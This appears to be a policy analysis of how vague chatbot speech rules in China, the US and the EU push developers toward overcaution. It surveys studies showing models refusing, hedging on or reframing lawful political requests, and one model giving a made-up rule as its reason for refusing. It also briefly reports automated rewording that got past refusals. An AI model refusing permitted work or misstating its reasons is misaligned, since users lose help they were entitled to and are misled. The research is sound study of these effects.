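| 20 | 73.5 | 12.0 | 85.5 | 99.4 |
| 45 | 0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

If the correct reading of the rule is the average one, which requires avoiding 50 topics, a firm avoids about 17 more topics than required when the standard deviation of possible readings is 10, and nearly 24 more when it is 20. At 45, the possible readings are spread so widely that avoiding one more topic never saves more than 0.89 in expected penalties, which is less than the 1 it costs. The firm therefore avoids no topics and accepts an 87% chance of a penalty.

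At a standard deviation of 30, the firm still avoids about 73 topics, but slightly above that the number drops abruptly to zero. At 35, the formula still gives 68 topics, but avoiding them would bring the expected cost to 98.4, compared with 92.3 for avoiding none.

This result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Doubling L to 200 raises the best choice from 67 to 70 topics at a standard deviation of 10, from 74 to 83 at 20, and from zero to 98 at 45. A very vague rule leads firms to give up when the penalty is modest compared with the cost of caution, but makes them extremely cautious when the penalty is heavy. A Chinese developer that could lose its whole home market is probably closer to the second case. An American vendor can decline federal work, so it need not accept a potential loss larger than the work is worth.

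### Slight breaches and second chances

In Calfee and Craswell's original version, x measures harm instead of caution, and the penalty usually grows with the harm. They describe two opposing effects of uncertainty. A firm that breaks the rule might get away with it, which weakens its reason to comply. But each extra bit of compliance makes a penalty less likely, which gives the firm a reason to do more than the law asks. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Even if officials are equally likely to be too strict and too lenient, the two errors don't cancel out.

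Whether a firm overcomplies depends especially on the penalty for a slight breach. Calfee and Craswell use the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. If a slightly careless railway must pay for all the damage, it has a strong reason to take more care than the rule requires. If it must pay only for the extra damage its carelessness caused, a slight breach costs almost nothing, and the railway never overcomplies in their model.

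Chinese tests resemble the first arrangement, since a model just below the pass mark fails, although its provider can train it further and retake the test. The Energy Department's clause is closer to the second, since a vendor with a slightly slanted chatbot gets a chance to fix it. The vendor's first breach may therefore cost no more than the correction. In the example above, with a standard deviation of 10, the firm avoids nothing once the penalty falls below about 70. A right to correct mistakes could therefore lead vendors to wait for complaints instead of making their chatbots avoid politics.

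Calfee and Craswell also show that firms overcomply more if they dislike risk. A startup with one product and one large customer may dislike risk more than Microsoft does.

*Probabilistic Compliance* drops the usual theory of deterrence and finds that lower uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions, the opposite of the example's result at moderate levels of vagueness. It also finds that the market for legal advice reduces compliance over time. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or by reminding everyone that it is still ambiguous. If that account fits AI companies, experienced lawyers may gradually learn how little the companies can do and still comply with terms like "nonpartisan" or "systemic risk".

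The example also suggests that vagueness raises firms' costs even when they never pay a penalty, since the expected cost goes up from 50 to 85.5 as the standard deviation increases from 0 to 20. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that greater legal uncertainty harms firms if worse breaches bring a higher chance of enforcement or a heavier sanction. It also finds that firms can benefit from uncertainty if they act only with advance approval from a cautious regulator. China's filing resembles such approval, but officials can still punish a provider for what its chatbot writes after launch, so Chinese developers may not benefit much.

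### When too much caution also costs

So far the firm has had no legal reason to worry about avoiding too many topics. Now suppose officials also set an upper limit and charge a penalty M for exceeding it. If G(x) is the probability that the upper limit is below x, and g is its density, the expected cost becomes

cx + L(1 − F(x)) + M·G(x)

and the condition for the best choice becomes

c + M·g(x) = L·f(x)

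Each additional topic now has a second drawback, a greater risk of exceeding the upper limit, so the firm stops sooner. Suppose the upper limit has a mean of 80 and the same standard deviation as the lower cutoff.

| Standard deviation of both limits | Topics avoided with no upper limit | With M = 50 | With M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 64 | 62 |
| 20 | 74 | 62 | 0 |

A penalty of 50 has little effect on overcompliance when both limits are fairly clear, but halves it when they are vaguer. A penalty of 100 is too high in the vaguer case, because the two limits then overlap so much that no number of topics is safe, and doing nothing costs less than trying to comply. A real company might leave the market instead.

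Calfee and Craswell discuss paying firms that turn out to have caused less harm than the law allowed, though they don't include a penalty for excessive caution. If the payment varies with the harm in the same way above and below the legal limit, uncertainty no longer distorts the firm's choice. They point out that every firm would have to appear in court to pay or be paid. A government could hardly run such a scheme for chatbot answers, since it would first have to put a price on each avoided subject.

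China's 5% cap on refusing permitted questions should make providers refuse less often. But they can still be cautious by repeating the official position instead of refusing. The model includes only one kind of caution, so it doesn't account for this substitution.

GSA's March draft also discouraged excessive caution by barring policy-based refusals, but the June draft dropped that bar. Under the June draft, a chatbot that deflects every political question would probably comply. The draft therefore limits excessive caution less than the Chinese test does, even though the American order arose partly from complaints about refusals.

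The EU has no penalty aimed at overcaution. The Code of Practice mentions freedom of expression but attaches no specific penalty to blocking too much lawful speech, so M in the model is zero or close to it. A European official could raise M by asking providers how many lawful requests their safeguards block and treating a high number as a fault.

European rules may not produce the most caution, because the penalties for too little caution also differ and most of the model's inputs are guesses.

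| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for too little caution | Officials can delay a launch or suspend a service, but the financial loss is a guess | The vendor knows what its contract is worth, but the chance of losing it is a guess | The law sets a maximum fine, but the likely fine and the chance of paying it are guesses |
| Penalty for too much caution | The cap is 5% of permitted questions, but how officials apply it in their own tests is a guess | The June draft has no general ban on refusals, so any penalty is a guess | No specific penalty |

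Nobody outside the companies knows how much they lose by being cautious either. A developer could estimate c by checking how many users leave after a refusal, but that figure would include people who left for other reasons. The spread of possible cutoffs is harder to estimate, because it depends only on what developers and their lawyers believe. Researchers could ask them where they think the cutoff is and how sure they are, but a developer might not want to tell outsiders which answers it considers illegal.

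Counting topics is also a simplification. Removing a left-wing slant from an American chatbot can create a right-wing one, so neither direction is always more cautious.

### Vagueness as a method of control

In the model, vagueness is a condition that firms have to live with. Perry Link (2002) argues in *The Anaconda in the Chandelier* that Chinese officials have used vagueness on purpose for decades. He compares the state's power to censor to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier above a room. The snake rarely moves and never explains what it forbids, so everyone underneath makes small adjustments, which in time feel natural.

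Link, a scholar of Chinese literature, wrote about people, long before chatbots. In 2001, Chinese police arrested two sociologists, Gao Zhan and Li Shaomin, for collecting "internal" documents, although many scholars did the same and some of the documents were on sale in bookshops. When Li asked why they had arrested him, his captors told him that he knew the reason himself. Link describes several uses of such vagueness:

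- It frightens more people. If scholars don't know what Gao did wrong, they have to consider that it might be what they are doing.
- It makes each person careful about more things, because any habit could be the offence.
- It helps interrogators, since a suspect who has to guess the charge may confess to something the police didn't know.
- It lets officials choose whom to punish and still cite a law.

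Most of these go beyond the model, which has one firm and a fixed penalty. One arrest can change many people's estimates of both the cutoff and the danger. Link knew of a young professor who studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, and who cancelled a research trip. She didn't think her subject was sensitive, but she didn't know which subjects were.

Companies can be more cautious than universities. After Li's arrest, the president of Princeton, where Li had earned his doctorate, wrote to Chinese officials asking for fair treatment. Li had also worked at AT&T for seven years, and former colleagues asked the company to help, but its public relations department declined. Link thinks threats against businesses may work even better than threats against scholars, because companies fear losing access to the Chinese market. The evidence is anecdotal, and he admits that self-censorship is hard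 to measure because people seldom acknowledge it and may not notice it in themselves.

Stern and Hassid (2012), in *Amplifying Silence*, ask what restrains most journalists and lawyers in China when punishment, imprisonment and violence affect far fewer than 1% of them. Part of their answer is "control parables", stories in which people speculate about why a colleague got into trouble and draw a lesson about what is dangerous. The lesson can change behaviour even if it is wrong. Developers might learn in the same way. If a chatbot disappears from Chinese app stores for a week without explanation, engineers at other companies may decide that its answer about a party leader was to blame, even if the real problem was a missed deadline.

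Such stories also circulate in democracies. When the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "woke AI", other developers could, without reading a contract, infer which companies officials dislike. But Anthropic could answer him in public, so outsiders heard both sides. Link's acquaintances often couldn't speak publicly, because the police had told them to keep the threats secret.

Deliberate vagueness only partly explains Chinese AI rules. Link contrasts China with the Soviet Union, which published handbooks of forbidden phrases. TC260-003 is somewhat closer to the Soviet method because it lists risks and requires keyword libraries, but each provider has to write its own library and guess what belongs in it. A government that wants useful chatbots has a reason to be clear about some things, because providers that are too afraid will make products nobody wants to use. The cap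 on refusals suggests that officials have noticed this.

### Caution about other people's speech

Legal scholars have a separate explanation for overcompliance, which applies even if the law is fairly clear. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) discusses "collateral censorship", in which the state threatens one party to control what another says. For example, if a government fines a website for its users' defamatory comments, the site will probably delete true accusations as well as false ones. Losing a few users hardly affects its business, but repeated liability for strangers' comments could ruin it.

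Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, argues that a website liable for comments deletes more than the commenters themselves would because its interests differ from theirs. He sees this difference as the problem, since all liability for speech causes some self-censorship. A person who exposes a dishonest employer may gain a reputation, revenge or the satisfaction of warning others. The website gains none of these, and deleting one comment hardly affects its advertising income. It also faces more risk, because the writer knows what happened at work while the site has thousands of comments to check and little time.

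In the model, this means that c is small for the company even if it is large for the person who wanted to speak, so the company ignores most of what its users lose. Halving c has the same effect on caution as doubling L, since only their ratio matters. At a standard deviation of 20, either change raises the number of avoided topics from 74 to 83.

The theory of collateral censorship may not apply to chatbots, because the developer can be seen as the speaker. Balkin sees no special problem when a company produces or publishes the speech itself, as a newspaper does, because the company then has an interest in defending that speech. Wu would also treat a company with a speaker's interests as a speaker. A chatbot's developer trains the model that writes the words, and China's Interim Measures give the developer the responsibility of a content producer.

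Wu's focus on interests supports the opposite conclusion for many requests. Someone who asks for a rally speech about hidden flood deaths may care passionately about it. The developer earns the same monthly fee whether or not the chatbot writes the speech, so it has about as little to gain as a website does from one comment. It also has no way to check the death toll. The argument is weaker when people ask for the chatbot's own view, and weaker still for a product marketed on its opinions, such as Gab's Arya, which would lose much of its appeal if it dodged politics.

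Competition also discourages caution, because users can switch to another chatbot if one refuses too much. This may help explain why Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found fewer refusals after 2024. Wu accepts that customers can put some pressure on intermediaries but lists obstacles, including a lack of real choice and users who don't know what a company has blocked. Those obstacles are greatest in China, where the same rule applies to every public chatbot. They also matter elsewhere if companies deflect questions, because a user who gets a bland answer may not realise that a competitor would give a better one.

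### Compliance on paper

These accounts predict that firms will be too cautious. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a different response to unclear law, in which organisations produce evidence of compliance and otherwise carry on as before. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises her 1992 article on American civil rights law. The law banned discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to decide what it meant and how to measure their compliance. Many created equal opportunity offices, policies and complaint procedures. These could help employees, but could also be symbolic and leave hiring and promotion unchanged.

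An AI developer has similar options. It can come close to meeting OMB's minimum requirements by writing a long policy on neutrality, publishing a model card and opening an inbox for complaints. A European provider could describe an elaborate process for assessing manipulation and conclude that the risk is acceptable. In China, a company can fill its question bank with easy questions.

The model can include this response if officials count documents as caution. Suppose the standard deviation is 10, and a set of reports costs the firm 5 and leads officials to treat it as though it had avoided 30 more topics than it has. The firm's best choice is then to avoid about 37 topics instead of 67, and its expected cost falls from 71 to 46. It looks as careful as before but avoids fewer topics than the average reading of the rule requires. If officials then ignored the reports and tested the chatbot,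 the firm would have a 91% chance of a penalty.

Whether an unclear rule changes a chatbot's answers depends partly on what officials examine. China's regulator tests chatbots before launch, which makes paperwork less useful to firms, at least on the questions the regulator asks. The Energy Department can act on an American chatbot's default behaviour, and GSA wants its own benchmarks, but an agency that uses only OMB's minimum list will mostly see documents. The EU's AI Office can also test models, but its staff is small, so it will have to rely on providers' reports for many risks.

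People who worry about censorship may welcome symbolic compliance. If "systemic risk" could be stretched to cover lawful arguments about immigration, a provider that responds only with paperwork does not restrict those arguments. But the same tactic would let a provider ignore a real danger of mass manipulation.

Paperwork can also change what the rule means. Edelman argued in later work that American judges came to accept employers' policies and procedures as evidence of nondiscrimination, sometimes without checking whether they worked. Similarly, if federal agencies buying AI get used to accepting a model card and an email inbox as proof of neutrality, vendors will in effect have decided what "nonpartisan" requires.

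## What Chinese and Western models refuse to say

Paperwork can hide how little a rule has changed, so researchers have also looked at what chatbots write. They give Chinese and Western models the same political requests and compare the replies. Counting refusals is fairly easy, but explaining them is harder. If a chatbot won't help to organise a protest in Beijing, there are at least four possible reasons:

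- The rule forbids the answer, and the developer is complying.
- The rule allows the answer, but the developer wasn't sure and blocked it anyway, which is overcompliance.
- The developer would have avoided the subject without any rule, out of ordinary caution.
- The model picked up the habit from its training text, and nobody at the company chose it.

The user may see "I can't help with that" in all four cases, so researchers can only tell the cases apart by finding a pattern that one explanation predicts and another doesn't.

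### The same request about China and elsewhere

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared nine Chinese and non-Chinese models on 145 political questions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). The Chinese models refused more often, especially on subjects sensitive in China. Pan and Xu attribute the difference to the Interim Measures and later enforcement campaigns, according to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The developer's country mattered much more than the question's language. This suggests that training text is not the whole explanation, because a model that learned from censored Chinese writing should do noticeably worse in Chinese, wherever its developer is based. But Chinese developers probably use more of that writing, so training text could still explain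 part of the difference.

Chinese and American developers differ in much more than the law, which weakens any comparison between companies. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by giving the same model versions of a request that differed by only a few words. They wrote 216 requests in English about 18 policies, such as pension reform and rules on where people may protest. In each request, the user either supports or opposes the government's policy, and wants help either with organising other people or with a solo task such as writing an opinion piece. The requests are set in a pair of Chinese, foreign or invented cities, and all describe lawful, peaceful activity.

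Ten models answered, five Chinese and five American. The Chinese models included Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fifth model from each country was a small open-weight model.

| Requests refused | Chinese models | American models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
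| Set in a foreign country | 24.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% | 48.6% |
| Solo task | 32.6% | 0.5% | 5.6% |

Kimi, for example, gave a user a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, Kimi declined and pointed the user to official channels.

General caution can't explain this, because the requests were otherwise identical. But setting the request in China raised refusal rates for the American models too, by 23 percentage points compared with 62 for the Chinese models. No American law requires those refusals. The cause might be concern for users who could be arrested, or the way people write about protest in China, and it may affect the Chinese models too. The 39-point difference is a rough guide to the effect of factors specific to the Chinese models,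 including the law and their developers' training text and business choices.

The Chinese models also refused requests for help with organising more often than requests for criticism. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in *support* of the government, but only 41.7% of solo requests opposing it. Liu and colleagues point to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors allow much criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. For harmless community events such as a charity book drive, asking for help with organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

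A model that refuses to help organise a protest in two Chinese cities could be complying with Article 4, which covers content that undermines social stability. An official might apply that to any protest. Refusing to write the opinion pieces is harder to defend. In one, the user opposes the government's rules on protest zones but wants to cite official statistics and answer each opposing argument fairly. Article 4 doesn't clearly forbid that, so a refusal looks more like overcompliance.

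Confusing criticism with organising doesn't explain why the models refused to criticise. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to label the requests instead of carrying them out, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95.2% of the solo political tasks as not involving organising. Doubao refused even to label most of the requests to organise people in China. The experiment can't show whether the refusals came from developers' fear of the regulator, safety training on other subjects that also affected how the models handle politics, or the training text.

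The four Chinese developers also differed in what their models refused under the same law. Doubao refused 61.1% of requests about foreign countries, while the other three refused between 11% and 13%. Asking for help with organising raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 percentage points but made almost no difference to DeepSeek's. This variation is unsurprising because TC260-003 requires each provider to write its own criteria.

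National averages are less reliable than these comparisons within a model. In a separate test, the researchers used 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as rigging an election, and 58 comparably serious requests with no political content, such as hacking. The American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the others, while the Chinese models refused 88.8% and 100%. The gap between the two countries' models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers regrouped the eight models in all 70 possible ways, and about a quarter of the groupings gave a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were excluded. A high refusal rate also isn't necessarily a fault, since declining to help rig an election is hardly censorship.

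### Hedged answers in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Asking for help with organising had about the same effect as in English, but the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 points in English to 18 in Chinese.

Some of the caution had shifted from open refusals to less obvious replies. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers (22% in an appendix) redirected the user, hedged heavily or otherwise avoided helping directly without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. If these replies count as failures to help, the gap widens again to 32 points. Counting only open refusals therefore underestimates how often the models withhold help in Chinese.

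The researchers call these replies deflections, but many gave part of the help the user wanted. They counted replies that only mentioned official channels as refusals, so the 23% is better evidence of partial help than of deflection in the strict sense. The scoring of the Chinese answers is also preliminary, and no American model was tested in the Chinese version, so Western models might also hedge more in Chinese.

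China's 5% cap on refusing permitted questions may encourage providers to have their models give heavily qualified answers instead, because these may not count as refusals. Until November 2025, providers could also test their models only in Chinese, which gave them a reason to adjust refusals carefully in Chinese and leave cruder ones in English. Outsiders can't check whether they did.

### From refusing to retelling

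Instead of refusing, a model can answer with the government's version of events. Yang and colleagues looked for this in nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English, most of them about pictures of sensitive subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's account. One answer that did so described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade", and another described a detention facility as a vocational training centre.

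The most striking result comes from four successive models in Alibaba's Qwen series.

| Model | Release | Refused | Advanced the government's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Judged only by its refusals, Qwen seems to have become more open. Yang and colleagues found that software searching for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of answers that advanced the official account.

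China's 5% cap could have encouraged this change, but it dates from February 2024, before all four releases. No change in the test numbers explains the jump between January and September 2025. Greater ability might explain part of the jump. The typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which leaves more room for the government's account, and a model has to recognise a picture of a dissident before it can repeat what the government says about her. Four models are also too few to establish a trend.

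The influence of training text is clearer here than in the other studies. The models advanced the official account in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. The two Western models, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2, showed the same pattern at lower rates of 6.4% in Chinese and 1.6% in English. Their developers had no obvious reason to please Beijing, but they trained the models on internet text, and much of the Chinese writing online follows the government's line.

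Overall, Chinese models advanced the official account in 12.9% of answers, compared with 4.0% for the two Western models. The size of the difference depends on the judge, with the Chinese rate 3.2 times as high by Claude's labels but only 1.6 times as high by GPT-5.5's. With only two Western models, both from 2024, the difference isn't statistically significant. Most of the difference is in answers about sensitive images, which suggests something more specific than a general difference in quality. The true rates are probably higher for both groups, since each judge found less than half of the cases that a majority of three human experts identified. But the experts agreed much less about official framing than about refusals.

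TC260-003 doesn't require a chatbot to repeat the government's account. If a chatbot does so, either its developer went further than the standard requires or the model learned the account from its training text, and these results don't show which.

### Filters and trained behaviour

A refusal can come from the model or from a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A filter affects only the people who use the service that runs it, but a refusal that the developer trained into the model remains wherever someone installs the model, including in countries where the rule behind it doesn't apply.

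Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) found a clear example of a filter in *InfoOps Bench*. The benchmark mainly tests whether models will write posts that spread Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. As a check, the researchers also asked 19 models for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. They put each claim into four English prompts, for 200 of each kind, and counted a post only if it did not weaken the claim.

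| Model | Posts about uncontroversial facts | Posts about claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 98% | 90% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 83% |

Repression is a more delicate subject than the Olympics, so ordinary caution could explain a small drop, such as the 12 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's two models and Kimi K3 dropped by between 55 and 78 points, which is too large a change for ordinary caution to explain.

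Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China before Kimi could answer. If Kimi had written a satisfactory post for all 55, its score would have risen from 24% to about 52%, still about 36 points below its score on uncontroversial facts. The visible filter therefore explains at most 28 points of the 64-point gap, and the rest must come from the model itself or from a hidden filter.

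Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that found censorship in the DeepSeek-R1 model itself as well as in DeepSeek's service. China's TC260-003 encourages this by requiring providers to screen training data as well as answers. When a model refuses to write about the Tiananmen killings for users in China, the provider is almost certainly complying with the rules. But the Measures don't cover services for users abroad, so the same refusal there restricts more than they require, even if the developer only wanted to avoid building two models.

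GLM 5.2 is an exception. Its score dropped by only 7 points, although its developer, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), has to obey the same law and helped draft TC260-003. Zhipu may rely on a filter in its Chinese service that an English test from outside wouldn't reach. If so, a developer can satisfy Chinese officials without restricting everyone else. Quelle and colleagues couldn't check this because they couldn't distinguish the effects of a model's training from those of an unannounced filter. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty and counted blocks by a platform as refusals.

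Many refusals are also easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used a program to reword refused requests from a separate set of 144 prompts, with up to 64 attempts for each. In preliminary results for English, rewording got the requested help in 74.5% of the cases that Chinese models had first refused and 40.7% of those that American models had. The published Chinese tests allow such weak refusals, but that doesn't explain why rewording worked on GPT-4o in 81.4% of cases and on Claude Opus 4.7 in only 8.3%.

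### Flyers against kings and presidents

Western models also avoid criticising some authoritarian governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, tested ten models by requesting protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones.

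Eight of the models came from American companies and two from DeepSeek. The researchers wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, where such flyers are legal, and switched off the content filters of the cloud services they used.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
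| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five of the flyers the researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused all five against Xi Jinping, as well as those against the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. In a reply about Turkey's President Erdoğan, it claimed that it couldn't write such material about "any political figure, regardless of country". The researchers found no sign of such a rule, and Claude hadn't applied one to Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting royalty when it refused a flyer about the King of Thailand. Users might well believe a model's explanation for refusing, but it is poor evidence of the actual reason.

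None of the three general-terms requirements explains this. China's Measures don't govern what American companies offer in Australia, and neither Western rule protects foreign rulers from criticism. If anything, the American order gives vendors a reason to fix the problem, since a chatbot that criticizes elected presidents but not dictators isn't obviously neutral.

The refusals don't closely follow the laws of the places concerned either. Taiwan protects political speech, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan. Training text seems a better explanation, because people often write about Taiwan as a sensitive subject.

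Concern for the user's safety may also play a part. The researchers asked the models whether there were good reasons to protest against each leader or institution. When the models said no, 57% of their explanations for restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Llama 4 Maverick often advised against protests in restrictive places but also said that nobody should support those governments, which suggests caution more than sympathy for the governments.

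Companies' choices also matter. Google made both Gemini models under the same laws, yet one refused nothing and the other refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the causes and that several may operate together.

The two DeepSeek models have gaps of 26 and 28 points in this test, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4's. They look more distinctive when they give opinions. Both always advised against protesting against the Chinese authorities, although DeepSeek-R1 sometimes found good reasons to protest against the Saudi crown prince.

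### Before and after the 2025 rules

None of these studies shows whether the American order or the AI Act changed what Western models refuse to say. That would require comparing answers from before and after the summer of 2025, but the Oversight Board, Liu and colleagues, and Quelle and colleagues all tested models in 2026, without an equivalent test from before the rules.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues have tested chatbots repeatedly. They examined six systems in February 2024, updated that work in April 2025 and published results for eight newer models in October 2025. For the October report, they gave each model 64 lawful but controversial prompts, 512 in all, on subjects such as elections, human rights and misinformation. These models refused less often than those tested in 2024. Models from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most open, and Alibaba's was uniquely restrictive on sensitive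 issues. Every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to set out abstract arguments than to write social media posts.

The researchers had noticed greater openness in some models by April 2025, more than three months before Trump signed the order and four months before the AI Act's duties applied. The trend can't have started because either rule took effect, though either could have strengthened or slowed it. Companies may also have responded to competition or to informal pressure from the new administration. Mistral's result gives no sign that the approaching duties had made the company more cautious, but Mistral is only one European developer.

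It's also unclear how the American order should affect refusals. A vendor worried about slanted answers might make its chatbot avoid politics, while one worried about slanted refusals might make it answer more political questions. These effects could cancel out in an average refusal rate.

### How to isolate a rule's effect

A fair test would put the same questions to models that a rule covers and to similar models that it doesn't, both before and after the rule takes effect. Its effect is then

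(covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Suppose vendors with federal contracts refused 20% of political requests before a neutrality clause and 30% afterwards, while vendors without contracts went from 20% to 26%. The clause's estimated effect is 10 − 6, or 4 percentage points. The subtraction removes changes that affected everyone, such as a trend toward more open chatbots. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the clause. If vendors without contracts became more cautious because they hoped to win one, the estimate would be too low.

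New versions of a model can behave differently without any change in the law, which makes a rule's effect hard to measure. Claude Opus 5 wrote posts that kept the full force of propaganda claims in 13.2% of cases, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. To isolate that effect, researchers would need many models, or two versions of the same product. They could compare the chatbot a vendor sells to an agency with its public one on the same day, or test one model from inside and outside the EU. But if a company changed its only model for everyone, both comparisons would show no difference even though the rule had worked.

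Researchers could run a Chinese open-weight model on their own computer and compare it with the developer's public service in China. That would reveal the service's filters, but not what the developer had changed in training to comply with the law. The best evidence of those changes would be the version of a chatbot that officials first tested and the version they accepted, but probably only the companies and the regulator have both.

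The tests would also have to be larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 25%, researchers need about 1,100 separate prompts in each round of testing, or fewer if they reuse the same prompts. With 64 prompts, a model with a true refusal rate of 20% could easily score anywhere from 10% to 30%.

Some prompts should ask for things the rule clearly forbids, and others for things it clearly allows. If developers did only what the rule required, refusals would rise for the forbidden requests and stay the same for the permitted ones. If the models also began to refuse, hedge or recite the official account in response to permitted requests, their developers would be overcomplying.

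## How a developer can contest the state's reading

A developer that can dispute an official's reading of a broad rule has less reason to overcomply, but the effect may be small unless it is likely to win in time. In the earlier example of a firm facing an uncertain rule, the penalty was 100. Suppose an appeal could recover 60 of that and lawyers cost 10. With an even chance of winning, the firm expects to lose 80 (the 40 it can't recover, half of the other 60, and the lawyers' 10). If the rule is moderately vague, the firm avoids about 65 topics, rather than the 67 it would avoid without an appeal. With a 90% chance of winning, the expected loss falls to 56, and the firm's best choice is to avoid no topics and appeal any penalty.

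### Appeals in China

The Interim Measures contain no appeal procedure, so a provider must use China's general laws on disputes with officials. It has 60 days to apply for reconsideration, a review by the government itself that is normally completed within another 60 days. If the national internet regulator made the decision, it reviews its own decision. The provider can also sue under the Administrative Litigation Law, usually within six months, and the trial court is supposed to rule within another six months.

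A suspension is the easiest measure to contest. When the order counts as a penalty, officials must give their reasons beforehand and hold a hearing if the company asks for one. A court can annul the order for weak evidence, a legal mistake, faulty procedure or abuse of power.

A blocked filing is harder to challenge, because officials can keep testing a model without ever refusing it. Companies can sometimes sue an agency that fails to act on an application within two months. But the Measures set no deadline for filings, and the regulator could say its tests aren't finished. A court would also have to decide whether accepting a filing is a reviewable decision or mere record-keeping. China's licensing law requires officials to meet deadlines and explain refusals, but these duties apply to filings only if filing legally counts as licensing, which scholars dispute.

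A provider can in principle seek review of a written order to remove content, but it has much less to challenge when the state advises it by phone to block a subject.

In court, a provider can't challenge Article 4 itself. Plaintiffs may ask judges to review some lower-ranking documents behind a decision, but not ministry rules such as the Measures. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but courts don't overturn rules on that basis. A provider could argue only that officials misapplied Article 4, for example because an answer about land seizures didn't harm the nation's image. The judges would be reviewing the decision of a regulator that is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and the Party also leads the courts.

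The order normally stays in force during the case. A court can suspend it to prevent irreparable damage, but only if doing so wouldn't harm national or public interests. Officials can easily argue that a dispute over socialist values involves both.

No generative AI provider is publicly known to have used any of these procedures, but providers may still disagree with the regulator's decisions. Some may have settled disagreements privately, and a company that sues still needs the same officials to accept its next model.

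### What a federal contractor can recover

An American agency might decide that a chatbot is partisan, find the vendor's correction inadequate and end the contract for default. Under the Contract Disputes Act, the vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The judges examine the facts afresh, and the agency has to prove the breach.

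Vague wording can help the vendor, because courts tend to interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. But a vendor that notices an obvious ambiguity is supposed to ask about it before signing. "Nonpartisan" is plainly open to interpretation, so an agency could argue that the vendor should have asked. A careful vendor would ask in writing how the agency tests for bias and keep the answer. It can also protest the terms to the Government Accountability Office, but only before bidding closes. The office normally decides within 100 days.

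A vendor that wins its challenge usually doesn't get the contract back. The board or court treats the termination as one "for convenience", as if the agency had ended the contract for its own reasons. The vendor is paid for its work and reasonable closing costs, but not for future profits. For example, if a three-year contract earns $400,000 a year in profit and the agency ends it after the first year, a vendor that wins clears its record but still loses $800,000 in profit.

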